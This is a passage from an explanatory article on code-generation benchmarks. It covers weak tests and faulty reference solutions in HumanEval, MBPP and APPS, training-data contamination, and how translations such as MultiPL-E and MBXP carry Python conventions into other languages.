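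| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% | 51% |

For each of the four models, about one in seven of the answers that passed was wrong. The last column is more worrying. HumanEval's tests caught almost all of GPT-J's wrong answers but only half of GPT-4's, probably because a strong model's mistakes tend to show up only on unusual inputs. Tests that were good enough for the models of 2021 can therefore be far too weak for later ones.

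The paper reports that scores fell by up to 28.9% of their original values. GPT-4's score fell by 12.2 percentage points, from 88.4% to 76.2%.

Liu and colleagues also report that the stricter tests change the ranking of the models, because the open models Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama overtake ChatGPT on HumanEval+. This finding is less solid. WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by two problems, 64.6% to 63.4%. When the models sample their answers at random instead, neither open model changes places with ChatGPT, since WizardCoder is behind it on both versions of the test and Phind is ahead on both.

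The choice of tests mattered more than their number, since tests can run every line of a program without including the input that breaks it. Liu and colleagues first kept only enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution, meaning each path that an `if` can take. That left about 11 tests per problem, and GPT-4 still passed 141 problems. When they instead selected the tests that had caught wrong answers from other models, about 14 per problem, GPT-4 passed 129, close to the 125 it passed under the full set.

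### Faults in the answer key

EvalPlus depends on the reference solutions to supply the right outputs, so Liu and colleagues checked those too and found faults in 18 of the 164. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the faulty solutions decides whether a date is valid, and contains this check for months with 30 days:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
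    return False
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition is true for any day above 30, whatever the month. The solution therefore rejects December 31, 1999. None of HumanEval's own tests reveals the mistake.

HumanEval's scoring doesn't use the reference solutions, so these faults don't directly change anyone's score, but they matter to people who build on the test. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the solutions before generating new tests. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues, 2025) reports that extended versions have generally computed their expected outputs from the faulty solutions, and that versions for other programming languages copied the faults along with the problems. EvalPlus now also covers MBPP. Its version, MBPP+, has 35 times as many tests as the original, according to *DolphCoder* (2024).

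MBPP has similar faults. One task asks for the number of positive numbers in a list, but its reference solution uses `num >= 0` and so counts zero as positive.

Koohestani and colleagues revised HumanEval by hand. Their version, HumanEvalNext, corrects the solutions and descriptions, adds tests for cases such as empty inputs and negative numbers, and gives parameter types for every problem, whereas the original gives them only for the first 30. The work took over 100 hours, plus 16 for an independent reviewer, whose comments led to extra tests for 9% of the problems.

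Ten open models solved far fewer of the revised problems. Their average pass@1 was 11.28 percentage points lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, and another 19.94 points lower on the revised problems, a total fall of 31.22 points.

Koohestani and colleagues also made some of the problems harder on purpose, so the 31-point average fall doesn't measure how many HumanEval passes were false. The average is also distorted by CodeQwen1.5-7B, which dropped from 87.2% to 11.0%. Without it, the average fall is about 26 points, which is also the median. Koohestani and colleagues suspect that drops this sharp come from leaked test data. That's possible, but a change in the form of the questions could cause a similar drop in a model that had learned to answer in one particular way.

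### Is the false positive rate for APPS 1% or 60%?

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) found that about 30% of the programs that passed HumanEval's tests were wrong, as were about 60% of those that passed the APPS tests. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving contest problems, makes many attempts per problem, so these rates are higher than they would be for single answers. For their own collection, CodeContests, Li and colleagues generated additional tests, which brought the rate down to 4%.

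Hendrycks and colleagues had given a much more comforting figure for APPS a year earlier. They were concerned about lucky guesses on problems with only two or three tests, so they took every such problem that GPT-Neo had passed and checked the programs by hand. Of 12 passes on two-test problems, 8 were false. Of 6 passes on three-test problems, 1 was. They then calculated the false positive rate for the two-test problems like this:

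```text
8 / (890 − 4) = 0.9%
```

There are 890 two-test problems, and GPT-Neo solved four of them correctly, so the formula divides the false positives by all the wrong programs. This is a standard definition in statistics. It gives the chance that a wrong program passes, and it was low mainly because nearly all of GPT-Neo's programs were too broken to pass anything. Someone reading a score needs the chance that a passing program is wrong, which was 8 in 12, or 67%. (The sample is very small, so the exact figure means little.)

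In the half of APPS used for testing, 890 problems have two tests and 765 have three, together a third of that half. GPT-Neo's overall strict accuracy of 1.12% amounts to 56 problems. If the hand-checked passes come from that same run, nine of the 56 (16%) are known to be false, and 38 have not been checked.

The reassurance may not hold for better models. If wrong programs still passed only 0.9% of the time, a model that solved half of the two-test problems would have about four false passes and nearly 450 correct programs, too few false passes to worry about. But the HumanEval+ results suggest that the rate rises steeply as models improve, from 2% for GPT-J to 51% for GPT-4. APPS scores from recent models need the same kind of check before anyone relies on them.

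### Answers in the training data

One HumanEval docstring wrongly gives the median of -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15. The correct answer is 8, the midpoint of 6 and 10, the middle two values when the list is sorted. ChatGPT also answered 15 when Koohestani and colleagues gave it this task in December 2023. They consider this a sign of contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions were in the model's training data. A single answer is weak evidence, especially if the question contained the faulty example, but other researchers have searched the training data itself.

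Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched code from the Pile and the Stack, two public collections that developers use for training. For each problem, they slid a window the length of the reference solution along the code one character at a time and counted the edits needed to turn the text in the window into the solution. They passed the 500 closest matches to Dolos, a tool for catching student plagiarism that compares the grammatical structure of programs, so renaming the variables doesn't hide a copy. The final score was the higher of the two similarity scores, and a score of 100 counted as "seen".

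| Solutions found | In the Pile | In the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 164 problems | 20 (12.2%) | 31 (18.9%) |
| MBPP, 500 test problems | 18 (3.6%) | 104 (20.8%) |

The creators of the Stack had already tried to remove both tests by searching for matching text, and these are the matches that remained.

StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on the Stack, did much better on the problems it had seen. It solved 71.2% of the seen MBPP problems and 33.8% of the others, and on HumanEval it solved 64.5% and 22.6%. Seen problems may be easier, since simple programs are more common, so Riddell and colleagues tested CodeGen-NL on the 104 MBPP problems that StarCoderBase had seen. CodeGen-NL was trained on the Pile, which contains solutions to only two of them. It solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of the whole test, so these problems weren't easier for a model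 that had seen almost none of them.

The same comparison doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions found in the Pile are also in the Stack. Part of the HumanEval gap could therefore come from differences in problem difficulty.

The search can miss matches and also report false ones. It covers only part of each collection and looks for one solution per problem, though most problems have several. It also gave a perfect score to a match between the MBPP solution that counts numbers of at least zero and a function that counts numbers of at most zero. A model that had memorized that function would get the task wrong.

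Training on a solution doesn't always help a model, either. StarCoderBase failed some tasks even though the Stack held ten or more close copies of the answer. One of these tasks asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution just returns `N - 1`. Code that simple is common, and nothing connects it to this description. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) distinguishes between models trained on only a problem, only a solution, or both. It reports that training on only one of the two has different effects in code than researchers had found for ordinary text, and that most earlier studies of code looked only for complete samples.

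If contamination raised every model's score equally, comparisons between models would still be fair. Riddell and colleagues found that their three models stayed in the same order after they removed the problems seen in training, though the gap between StarCoderBase and the weaker Pythia on MBPP shrank. They warned that three models were too few for a general conclusion. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) disputes the result and reports that rankings differ between contaminated and uncontaminated tests.

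*MHPP* reports a much higher contamination rate for MBPP, 65.4% of the test problems. Its team used a leakage detector and found many of the problems on public sites such as GeeksforGeeks. This measure is broader than Riddell and colleagues' search for solutions in two collections, so the rates don't contradict each other. A likely cause of the contamination is that Google let its crowdworkers consult the internet while they wrote the problems.

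Developers usually try to remove test problems from their training data by searching for matching text. *DolphCoder*, for example, describes deleting training examples that shared word sequences with HumanEval or MBPP. This method misses reworded problems. *TRACER* (2026) looks for them in the data used for later stages of training. It first reduces each description to a plain statement of the task, so HumanEval's docstring about brackets becomes a sentence about checking whether a string of parentheses is correctly bracketed. This makes it much easier to recognise a training example that sets the same task in a different form.

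*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that near-copies of test problems in the training data undermine a score even when there are no exact copies. A high score then shows that a model can handle slight variations on familiar problems, which is less than most people take it to mean. Such near-copies are nearly unavoidable for tests like HumanEval, because no filter could remove every solution to its textbook exercises from GitHub without removing a lot of ordinary code.

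Riddell and colleagues did not run their search for APPS. Its problems come from public websites, so models have normally been exposed to them. In CodeContests, all of the training problems are older than the test problems. This protects against exposure in models trained on CodeContests, but not in a model trained later on the whole web.

### Scores near the ceiling

HumanEval scores rose from 28.8% for Codex in 2021 to 91.0% for GPT-4o in 2024, and Koohestani and colleagues describe recent models as close to 100%. At that level, the gap between two good models' scores is often smaller than the sampling error.

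The remaining failures are also weaker evidence about the models. *MHPP* found that, of the errors strong models such as GPT-4 made on MBPP, 10.6% came from unclear descriptions and another 8.2% from missing conditions or incorrect tests. A model that solves such a task may have guessed the intended meaning or seen the problem before.

HumanEval is still in heavy use. People downloaded it 82,000 times from Hugging Face in July 2025 alone. The papers of 2026 that report it mostly concern small or open models, or methods for getting more out of an existing model:

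- *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of how to train models from scratch, uses HumanEval, HumanEval+ and MBPP.
- *PaT* (2026), a method that lets a model plan only after a first attempt has failed, uses HumanEval and 175 MBPP problems, along with the extended tests from EvalPlus and harder contest problems. It warns that MBPP's visible assertions give an unfair advantage to methods that select or repair answers.
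- *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, from September, measures how the wording of a prompt affects scores on HumanEval+.
- The evaluation of the Italian model EngGPT2 compares it with other open models on HumanEval.

Researchers still have sensible reasons to use HumanEval. It takes little time and computing power to run, and small or partly trained models may score 30% or 60%, which leaves plenty of room for differences to show. Researchers also need a number they can compare with older papers. But a score of 94% doesn't prove that a small model has nearly caught up with the best ones, because harder tests often show a large gap.

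No single test has replaced HumanEval. Koohestani and colleagues counted 273 tests for AI in software engineering, 71 of them published in 2024, and found that a test's popularity had little to do with how well its creators maintained it. HumanEval+ is the simplest substitute, but it fixes only the weak test cases. It has the same 164 problems, so its coverage is just as narrow and its solutions are just as likely to be in the training data.

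LiveCodeBench handles contamination by continually collecting new contest problems, so researchers can limit a model's test to problems published after its training ended. MHPP keeps its tests and solutions private, and researchers submit their models' answers to get a score. BigCodeBench widens the coverage with 1,140 library-based tasks. SWE-bench gives a model a Python project from GitHub and a description of a real problem with it, rather than a short function to write. It then uses the project's tests to check whether the model's changes solve the problem.

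## Which parts of these tests are tied to Python, and how are they translated?

Scoring a HumanEval answer doesn't use the reference solution, so a translation of the problem to Java or Rust can leave the solution in Python. Almost everything else has to change, including some parts that don't look like Python.

### Python in the prompt, the tests and the scoring

The signature begins with Python's keyword `def` and follows Python's naming style. A Java programmer would write `incrList` instead of `incr_list` and would put the function inside a class. Types are harder to convert than names. Python doesn't require a function to declare the types of its parameters, but a Java, Rust or Go compiler rejects a function that omits them. Many HumanEval signatures have no type hints, and some hints are too vague. For example, `incr_list(l: list)` doesn't specify the type of the list's elements, which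 a Rust signature must include. MBPP prompts have no signature.

The docstring is mostly plain English, but "list", "tuple" (a fixed group of values, such as a pair) and "dictionary" are Python's names for kinds of data. Rust programmers would call a list a vector, and Perl programmers call a dictionary a hash. The `>>>` at the start of each doctest also comes from Python.

The tests are written in Python, and even their `==` depends on Python's rules. In Python, `[2, 3] == [2, 3]` is true because Python compares the lists item by item. In JavaScript, the same expression is `false` because `==` checks whether both sides are the same array in memory. A JavaScript test that kept the `==` would fail every correct answer that returns an array.

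Python's conventions also affect the expected results. HumanEval's `solution` problem adds up the odd numbers in even positions, and the result for `[5, 8, 7, 1]` is 12 because Python counts positions from zero. Lists in Lua, R and Julia start at position 1. A Lua programmer who read only the description would find 8 and 1 in the even positions and return 1, the only odd number there, but a test with the same values still requires 12.

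The stop strings that cut off the model's text, such as an unindented `def`, are also tied to Python, where a function ends when the indentation does. A closing brace ends a function in Rust and JavaScript, and the word `end` does in Ruby.

A time limit that suits Python is looser for a faster language. Simple loops often run tens of times faster in compiled C++, so a slow algorithm that times out in Python can pass in C++.

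### Contest problems need less conversion

APPS contains much less Python. Its problems come from websites that accept answers in many languages, so the statements rarely assume a particular one. In most of the testing problems, the tests are plain text. Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, call such problems language-agnostic. Only the human solutions, the program that runs the answers, and the starter code of the call-based problems are in Python. To score C++ answers to the standard input problems, a researcher mainly has to replace the step that runs Python with one that compiles and runs C++.

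The output can still depend on the language. Python prints the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, while C++ prints 0.3 unless the programmer sets the precision. A checker that compares text exactly would treat these as different answers.

*xCodeEval* (Khan, Bari and colleagues, 2023) uses the contest format to test models in several languages. It starts from 25 million programs submitted to Codeforces for 7,514 problems. To test whether a model can write a program from a description, it uses the same 952 problems, with an average of about 50 tests each, for all 11 languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Kotlin, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust.

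The evaluation program ExecEval supports 44 compiler and interpreter versions. It sorts answers into six outcomes: passed, wrong answer, failed to compile, crashed, too slow, and too much memory. HumanEval's program records most of these as "failed". The extra detail matters more when a test covers several languages, because a model that knows the algorithm but not Rust's rules will often write code that doesn't compile, while a wrong algorithm usually compiles and gives a wrong answer.

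Every language has the same test problems, but the training data contains 3.7 million solutions in C++ and only 6,334 in PHP, because Khan and colleagues had to use the languages that Codeforces users prefer.

### How MultiPL-E converts a problem

HumanEval and MBPP need translation, and MultiPL-E automates it. Cassano and colleagues wrote 18 small compilers, each of which converts problems from Python into one other language. The compilers can be small because the model writes the function body, so they convert only the signature, types, comments and tests. Those for Racket, Ruby, Lua and JavaScript take fewer than 50 lines of code each. Languages that require types need more, up to 479 lines for Swift.

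Before any conversion, Cassano and colleagues prepared the HumanEval problems by hand:

- They added the missing type hints and put all examples into the `>>>` format.
- They replaced randomized tests in two problems with fixed ones.
- They dropped three problems whose prompts contain a Python helper function, since converting the helper would mean converting a function body. One of these is `decode_cyclic`.

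This left 161 problems. The changes had little effect on Python scores. The open model InCoder scored exactly what its developers had reported, and CodeGen, also open, scored 19.2% instead of 18.3%.

Cassano and colleagues used 401 tasks from MBPP and worked out the types for the added signatures from the hidden assertions. For example, if the assertions call a function with `[3, 5]`, its parameter must be a list of integers.

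Each compiler then converts the values in the examples and tests. It converts a list, then each item in it, then any items inside those. Some conversions are tiny. The project's tutorial, NUPRL's *Evaluate a New Programming Language*, shows that turning a Python dictionary into a Perl hash only takes replacing each colon with `=>`. Other Python types have no exact counterpart:

| Python | Rust | Java | JavaScript | Perl |
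|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | `Vec` | `Vector` | Array | Array |
| Tuple | Tuple | Class from the javatuples library | Array | Array |
| Dictionary | `HashMap` | `HashMap` | Object | Hash |
| `True`, `False` | `true`, `false` | `true`, `false` | `true`, `false` | 1, empty string |

Translating the tests into R and Bash required more judgement. R lists can hold items of any type, but R programmers far more often use vectors, whose items must all have the same type. The R compiler produces a vector whenever possible, so that its output resembles the R code in models' training data. Bash has little support for structured data, so its compiler writes a list as space-separated text and explains the format in a comment. Cassano and colleagues left out C because it lacks natural counterparts for Python's data types.

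For the tests, the compiler chooses a comparison that looks inside data structures. In JavaScript, this means importing a function from a testing library.

The compiler also replaces Python's terms in the description. In HumanEval problem 95, the function must return `True` if a dictionary's keys are all lower case or all upper case. In the Perl version, the dictionary becomes a hash, and the function returns 1 or an empty string. The compiler keeps the word "integer", because it usually has its mathematical meaning, and keeps the `>>>` marks in every language, because not all languages have a similar format for examples.

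A script of about 20 lines per language then compiles the finished program if necessary, runs it with a time limit and records the result.

Up to five HumanEval problems fail to convert to some languages that require types. For example, `rounded_avg` normally returns text but returns −1 for invalid input. The Rust compiler doesn't support functions that can return either of two types. The C++ compiler defines a new type that can hold both, as a copy of the output in *Bud Eval Datasets* shows. A score in one language can therefore cover as few as 156 problems, compared with 161 in Python.

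Cassano and colleagues have since added several languages to the system. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (2025) used it to evaluate translation between programming languages and ran MBPP in 17 languages.

### Problem 136, from Python to Rust

HumanEval problem 136 asks for two numbers from a list, the largest negative one and the smallest positive one. This is a shortened version of the prompt, with the description reworded:

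```python
def largest_smallest_integers(lst):
    """Return a tuple of the largest negative and the smallest
    positive integer in a list, with None for a missing one.
    largest_smallest_integers([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
    """
```

Under MultiPL-E's rules, the Rust version looks roughly like this:

```rust
/// Return a tuple of the largest negative and the smallest
/// positive integer in a vector, with None for a missing one.
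/// >>> largest_smallest_integers(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7])
/// (None, Some(1))
fn largest_smallest_integers(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>) {
```

The description has moved above the function, and "list" has become "vector". The signature now states the types, with `isize` for whole numbers.

The biggest change is in the result. A Python variable can hold either a number or `None`. In Rust, a variable of type `isize` always holds a number, so a number that might be missing needs the type `Option<isize>`. If there is a number, the program has to wrap it in `Some`, so `(None, 1)` becomes `(None, Some(1))`.

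The tests follow the model's code:

```rust
}

fn main() {
    let candidate = largest_smallest_integers;
    assert_eq!(candidate(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
    assert_eq!(candidate(vec![1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]), (Some(-2), Some(1)));
}
```

Some translated tests start with a closing brace because the scoring program cuts off the model's text just before the first brace at the left margin. The brace in the tests then closes the function.

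Cassano and colleagues print a wrong Python answer that Codex gave to this problem. If the list has no negative numbers, the code stores `None` in place of the group of negative numbers and then calls `max` on it, which crashes. In Rust, the `max` of an empty sequence is simply `None`, and otherwise it is the largest item wrapped in `Some`. A correct Rust body therefore needs no special case:

```rust
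    let a = lst.iter().copied().filter(|&x| x < 0).max();
    let b = lst.iter().copied().filter(|&x| x > 0).min();
    (a, b)
```

The translation keeps the task the same, but the case that Codex got wrong in Python needs no special handling in Rust, so the translated problem may be easier for a programmer who knows Rust.

A careless translation of this problem can contradict itself. ReuvenP describes an example from HumanEvalPack, another translated set, in a Hugging Face discussion question titled *Is the signature in Rust/136 correct?* The Rust signature returns `Vec<i32>`, a list of plain integers that can't contain `None`, but the description still says to return `None` when a number is missing. ReuvenP noticed the mismatch because ChatGPT kept "failing" the problem and its output stated that the signature didn't match the instructions.

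### Numbers that only fit in Python

HumanEval problem 139, `special_factorial`, multiplies together the factorials of the numbers from 1 to n, so n = 4 gives 1 × 2 × 6 × 24 = 288. One test uses n = 7, for which the correct result is 125,411,328,000. This result is also a theorem in *human-eval-lean*, which translates HumanEval into Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them.

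Python's integers can grow as large as memory allows. The `int` type in Java, and usually in C++, has 32 bits and can't go above 2,147,483,647. In HumanEval's `special_factorial` problem, the function must return the product of the factorials from 1! to n!. One test uses n = 7, for which the answer is 125,411,328,000. A Java function that stores this product in an `int` loses the highest bits and returns 857,276,416 without crashing. In Java, the problem therefore also tests whether the programmer chose a large enough type, which Python programmers don't have to think about.

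MultiPL-E converts Python's `int` to `long` in both languages. A `long` has 64 bits in Java and on most C++ systems other than Windows, so the correct result fits there, and seeing `long` in the signature is a hint that the result may be large. If MultiPL-E had used Java's `int` for the return type, no Java function could have returned the right answer. For n = 9 the result has 22 digits and would not fit in 64 bits either, but the tests stop at n = 7.

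Decimal numbers lose some precision when MultiPL-E translates the tests into Java and C++. Python's `float` keeps about 16 significant digits, but the Java and C++ `float` types that replace it keep only about seven.

### HumanEval-X and MBXP

Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *CodeGeeX*, rewrote HumanEval by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. Their version, HumanEval-X, keeps all 164 problems, each with a prompt, a reference solution and tests in all five languages, including Python, for a total of 820 problem-solution pairs. They also use it to test translation between languages. The model gets a solution in one language and the function signature in another, but no problem description, so it can't solve the problem from scratch.

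The tests in HumanEval-X were rewritten by hand, so they could be changed to suit each language. Python's `bin` function converts 3 to `0b11`, but the equivalent Java function returns `11`, so the Java tests leave out the prefix. HumanEval-X also adjusts tests that involve rounding, because Python rounds a number that ends in exactly .5 to the nearest even integer, and the other four languages normally don't.

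MultiPL-E keeps Python's behaviour instead. `rounded_avg` takes two integers, averages all the integers from the first to the second, rounds the result and returns it in binary. The table compares the results required by two of the tests in MultiPL-E's C++ version with those from the two most obvious ways to write the rounding in C++.

| Input | Exact average | Required result | C++ `round` | C++ whole-number division |
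|---|---|---|---|---|
| 996, 997 | 996.5 | 996 | 997 | 996 |
| 560, 851 | 705.5 | 706 | 706 | 705 |

Each method fails one of the tests. The expected text must also start with `0b`, a prefix that a C++ programmer would have no reason to add if the prompt had no examples. HumanEval-X avoids this difficulty, but its expected results can differ between languages, so its problems are not identical in all five.

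Athiwaratkun and colleagues at Amazon used fixed rules, as Cassano and colleagues did, to convert HumanEval and MBPP into 12 other languages. They call the MBPP version MBXP. They had first tried Facebook's TransCoder, but it made too many mistakes, such as changing the function name `is_undulating` to `isAbundulating` and turning a list of lists into a piece of text.

MBXP and MultiPL-E differ in ways that can affect scores:

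- **Types.** MBXP works out the types from the values in the tests and picks the most general one that fits. It also turns every tuple into a list. A list of pairs such as `("pink", 6)` becomes `List<List<Object>>` in Java, where `Object` can be almost anything. Cassano and colleagues consider this less natural than their own, more precise types.
- **Tests.** MBXP prompts include the three MBPP assertions as examples, and the scoring uses the same three. MultiPL-E hides them.
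- **End of the function.** MBXP stops the model after the closing brace of the first function. In Java and C#, it then adds the brace that closes the class.

A model's MBPP score in Java can therefore depend on which of the two translations a researcher used.

Neither system translates the reference solutions, so a mistake in a converted test could make a problem impossible without anyone noticing. Athiwaratkun and colleagues wanted reference solutions in the new languages for other kinds of evaluation, so they had a model generate up to 10,000 answers per problem and kept those that passed the converted tests. They found at least one passing answer for 96% of the problems in JavaScript and 93% in both Java and PHP, so those tests can at least be passed. The remaining problems may have faulty tests or may be too hard for the model. Annotators reviewed the Java and JavaScript versions and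 traced almost all the faults they found to the original MBPP, such as the missing instruction to return only the four most common words.

### How translation choices change the score

Cassano and colleagues measured the effect of the conversion steps by giving `code-davinci-002`, the later version of Codex, four versions of the HumanEval prompts in every language. The first kept Python's terms and the Python values in the examples. The second converted only the values, the third converted both, and the fourth kept Python's terms but removed the examples.

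Converting the terms as well as the values raised the scores by a small but statistically significant amount (p = 0.03). Converting the values in the examples made no detectable difference, but removing the examples clearly lowered the scores. Codex apparently learned something useful from the examples even when their values were written in Python.

None of these changes had much effect on Codex's performance in its strongest languages. They had more effect in Bash, PHP, Perl, R, Rust, Swift and TypeScript. In six of these seven languages, Codex also did not do much better on MBPP than on HumanEval, although MBPP was generally easier for it. This may be because the MBPP prompts in MultiPL-E contain no examples, but Cassano and colleagues didn't test this by adding them.

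They also changed single details of the prompts in a few languages:

| Language | Change | Effect on Codex's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Racket | Multi-line comments instead of single-line ones | +1.9 points |
| PHP | Multi-line comments instead of single-line ones | −3.1 points |
| Perl | No names for the function's arguments | −8 points |
| TypeScript | `Any` in place of every type in the signature | −2.5 points |
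| Python | No type hints | No significant change |

The 8 points in Perl are worth about 13 problems. A traditional Perl function doesn't list its parameters in the signature, and all the arguments arrive together in an array named `@_`. MultiPL-E's compiler therefore adds a first line that gives them names:

```perl
sub add {
    my($x, $y) = @_;
```

Without that line, the model has to work out the number and order of the arguments from the description and examples. Someone who left it out could have concluded that Codex was much worse at Perl.

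Even the smaller effects matter when researchers compare languages. A different style of comment lowered Codex's pass@1 in PHP by 3.1 points, which is more than the 2.3 points separating its higher JavaScript score from its Python score.

The TypeScript result only partly supports Cassano and colleagues' preference for precise types over MBXP's general ones, because they replaced every type with `Any`, while MBXP uses general types only where the values are mixed. Type checking itself didn't seem to lower Codex's scores. When they ran its TypeScript programs without checking the types first, the scores didn't change significantly, so the type checker had mostly rejected programs that would have failed anyway.

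This sensitivity may arise partly because the prompts never name the language, so the model has to infer it from the signature, the wording and the examples. Codex often responded to Racket prompts with Markdown, a format for text documents. Cassano and colleagues suspect this happened because the first line of a Racket file, `#lang racket`, looks like a Markdown heading.

The sampling settings also come from Python. Chen and colleagues found the best temperatures by experimenting with Python problems, and Cassano and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.8 for every language. Zheng and colleagues lowered top-p from 0.95 to 0.9 for Go and JavaScript when their own model, CodeGeeX, wrote ten or more answers per problem, but left it at 0.95 for the competing models. Cassano and colleagues accept that other settings might suit other languages better, but finding them would have taken more computing power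 than an academic group has.

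## Does a Python score predict performance in other languages?

Suppose model A scores 90% on HumanEval and model B scores 80%. These scores might predict performance in Rust in three ways. The level might carry over, so that A also solves about 90% of the same problems in Rust. The ranking might carry over without the level, if both models lose 20 points in Rust but A stays ahead. Gains might also carry over, so that the training that raised A's Python score also raised its Rust score. Someone choosing between the models for a Rust project needs the ranking to carry over, and someone deciding how carefully to review Rust code needs the level to. A developer who tunes a model on Python tests and ships it to Rust programmers is relying on the gains.

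### Codex, CodeGen and InCoder in 19 languages

Cassano and colleagues ran three models on their translated versions of HumanEval and MBPP, including `code-davinci-002`, the later Codex model, which OpenAI had trained on several programming languages. On HumanEval, it scored 45.9% in Python and 2.3 points higher in JavaScript, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.43). Its scores in C++, Scala and TypeScript didn't differ reliably from Python either. It did reliably worse in the other 14 languages, though it still scored above 40% in Java, PHP, Ruby, Rust and Lua.

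Finding no reliable difference does not show that the scores are equal, because a real gap of two or three points can go undetected with only 161 problems. Still, Codex's Python score alone would have predicted its score in about half of the 19 languages to within six points.

The same guess would have failed for the other two models. CodeGen, a 16-billion-parameter model, scored 19.2% in Python. Its developers had trained it on a large collection of mostly ordinary text, then on code in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. Of the languages Cassano and colleagues tested, it did best in those from that list, and it also did well in TypeScript, which closely resembles JavaScript. Its Ruby scores were too low for a reliable statistical estimate. InCoder, with 6.7 billion parameters and about a third of its training code in Python, did significantly better in Python than in any other language.

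On MBPP, the pattern changed for two of the three models. Codex did reliably better in Python than in all 18 other languages, including the four that had matched Python on HumanEval. InCoder scored 15.5% in Python, about the same as on HumanEval, but did better in TypeScript, JavaScript and PHP. CodeGen's results were much the same as before, apart from a surprisingly good one in D, a rare language that wasn't in its code training data. So even with the same model and translation method, the best language can depend on the set of problems.

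Leaked solutions might explain part of this. Codex's training data is secret and may include Python solutions to both tests, whereas the translated versions were new. Cassano and colleagues argue that any leak had a negligible effect, because Codex did as well in some of the new versions as in Python. But without a leak, Codex might have scored lower in Python than in JavaScript. A leak would also explain Python's lead over every other language on MBPP, whose solutions are common online, but so would more training on Python code.

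These three models provide little evidence about whether Python rankings hold in other languages, because Codex's Python score was more than twice CodeGen's, and a lead that large is likely to persist in another language.

### Common languages, rare languages and Lua

An obvious guess is that a model does best in the languages it has seen most. Since OpenAI doesn't publish Codex's training mix, Cassano and colleagues estimated how common each language is from its share of activity on GitHub and its place in the TIOBE index, a ranking of programming languages by popularity. They sorted the 18 translated languages into four groups:

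| Group | Languages |
|---|---|
| High | C++, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| Medium | C#, Go, PHP, Ruby |
| Low | Perl, R, Rust, Scala, Swift |
| Niche | Bash, D, Julia, Lua, Racket |

Codex did reliably better in the common languages than in each of the other groups, and all three models did best in that group. But a language's group is a poor predictor of its individual score. Lua accounts for 0.2% of GitHub activity and was 25th in the TIOBE index, yet it was Codex's ninth-best language on HumanEval. Go accounts for 7.9% of GitHub activity, but Codex scored below 40% on it. Cassano and colleagues don't test an explanation, but Lua may be easy for tasks of this size because it is a small language with a single main data structure, the table, so a short function involves few choices specific to Lua.

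Languages that require type declarations did not prove harder overall for the models on either benchmark. The kind of data in a problem also had no significant effect. Models did badly on problems with tuples in many languages, but they did well in JavaScript, which has no built-in tuple type.

When Codex wrote Python, C#, Swift and Racket, its most common error that a compiler or checker could catch was using a name that doesn't exist. Some of these names were functions from a library the program hadn't imported, and others were Python-like keywords in a language that lacks them. Other mistakes were specific to one language. In Swift, Codex left out the labels that function arguments normally need, as in `add(2, 3)` instead of `add(a: 2, b: 3)`. In Racket, it got some of the basic syntax wrong. A Python test can't detect these language-specific mistakes.

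### Why researchers measured perplexity instead

Before translated tests existed, researchers compared languages using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens in the text. If every token gets a probability of 0.5, perplexity is 2, as if each token were one of two equally likely options. If every token gets 0.8, perplexity is 1.25.

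Perplexity is easy to measure because it requires only a sample of code in the language, without tests or a compiler. According to Cassano and colleagues, the study that introduced the PolyCoder model used perplexity to compare several models in 12 languages, but checked only in Python whether the code they generated worked.

Eleven of the languages in that study are also in the translated tests, so Cassano and colleagues compared Codex's perplexity in each with its pass@1 on HumanEval and found no strong correlation. Codex had its highest perplexity, meaning it predicted code worst, in JavaScript and TypeScript, two of the languages in which it wrote the most working programs. However, the perplexity scores probably came from an older version of Codex.

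The mismatch makes sense because perplexity in Java and perplexity in JavaScript are measured on different texts. A Java file might contain the line `public static void main(String[] args)`, and after the first few tokens the rest of the line is nearly certain. Lines like this lower Java's perplexity without making any problem easier to solve. A JavaScript file full of arbitrary names and web page text is harder to predict, but a model doesn't have to guess someone else's variable names to write a correct function.

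Perplexity is more useful within a single language and a fixed set of files. Larger Codex models predicted Python files better and also scored higher on HumanEval.

Scores for resemblance to a reference solution have a similar weakness. *Green AI* (2026), a study of small models that programmers can run on their own computers, reports a median syntactic resemblance score of 56.4 in Java and 43.0 in Python. The two languages scored about the same on tests that ran the code.

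### The same contest problems in twelve languages

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on open models. The researchers extended LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, from Python to 12 languages. They converted the problems that ask for a function to the standard input format that most APPS testing problems use. They ran 24 openly available models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and averaged each model's pass@1 over ten runs. The main results use problems published between February and May 2025, after most of the models' training data ends. As a check, they compared their Python scores with published LiveCodeBench scores and found an average difference of about three points.

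This table shows six of the models in eight of the languages. All but the last model reason at length before they answer.

| Model | Python | C++ | JavaScript | Go | C# | Rust | Ruby | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
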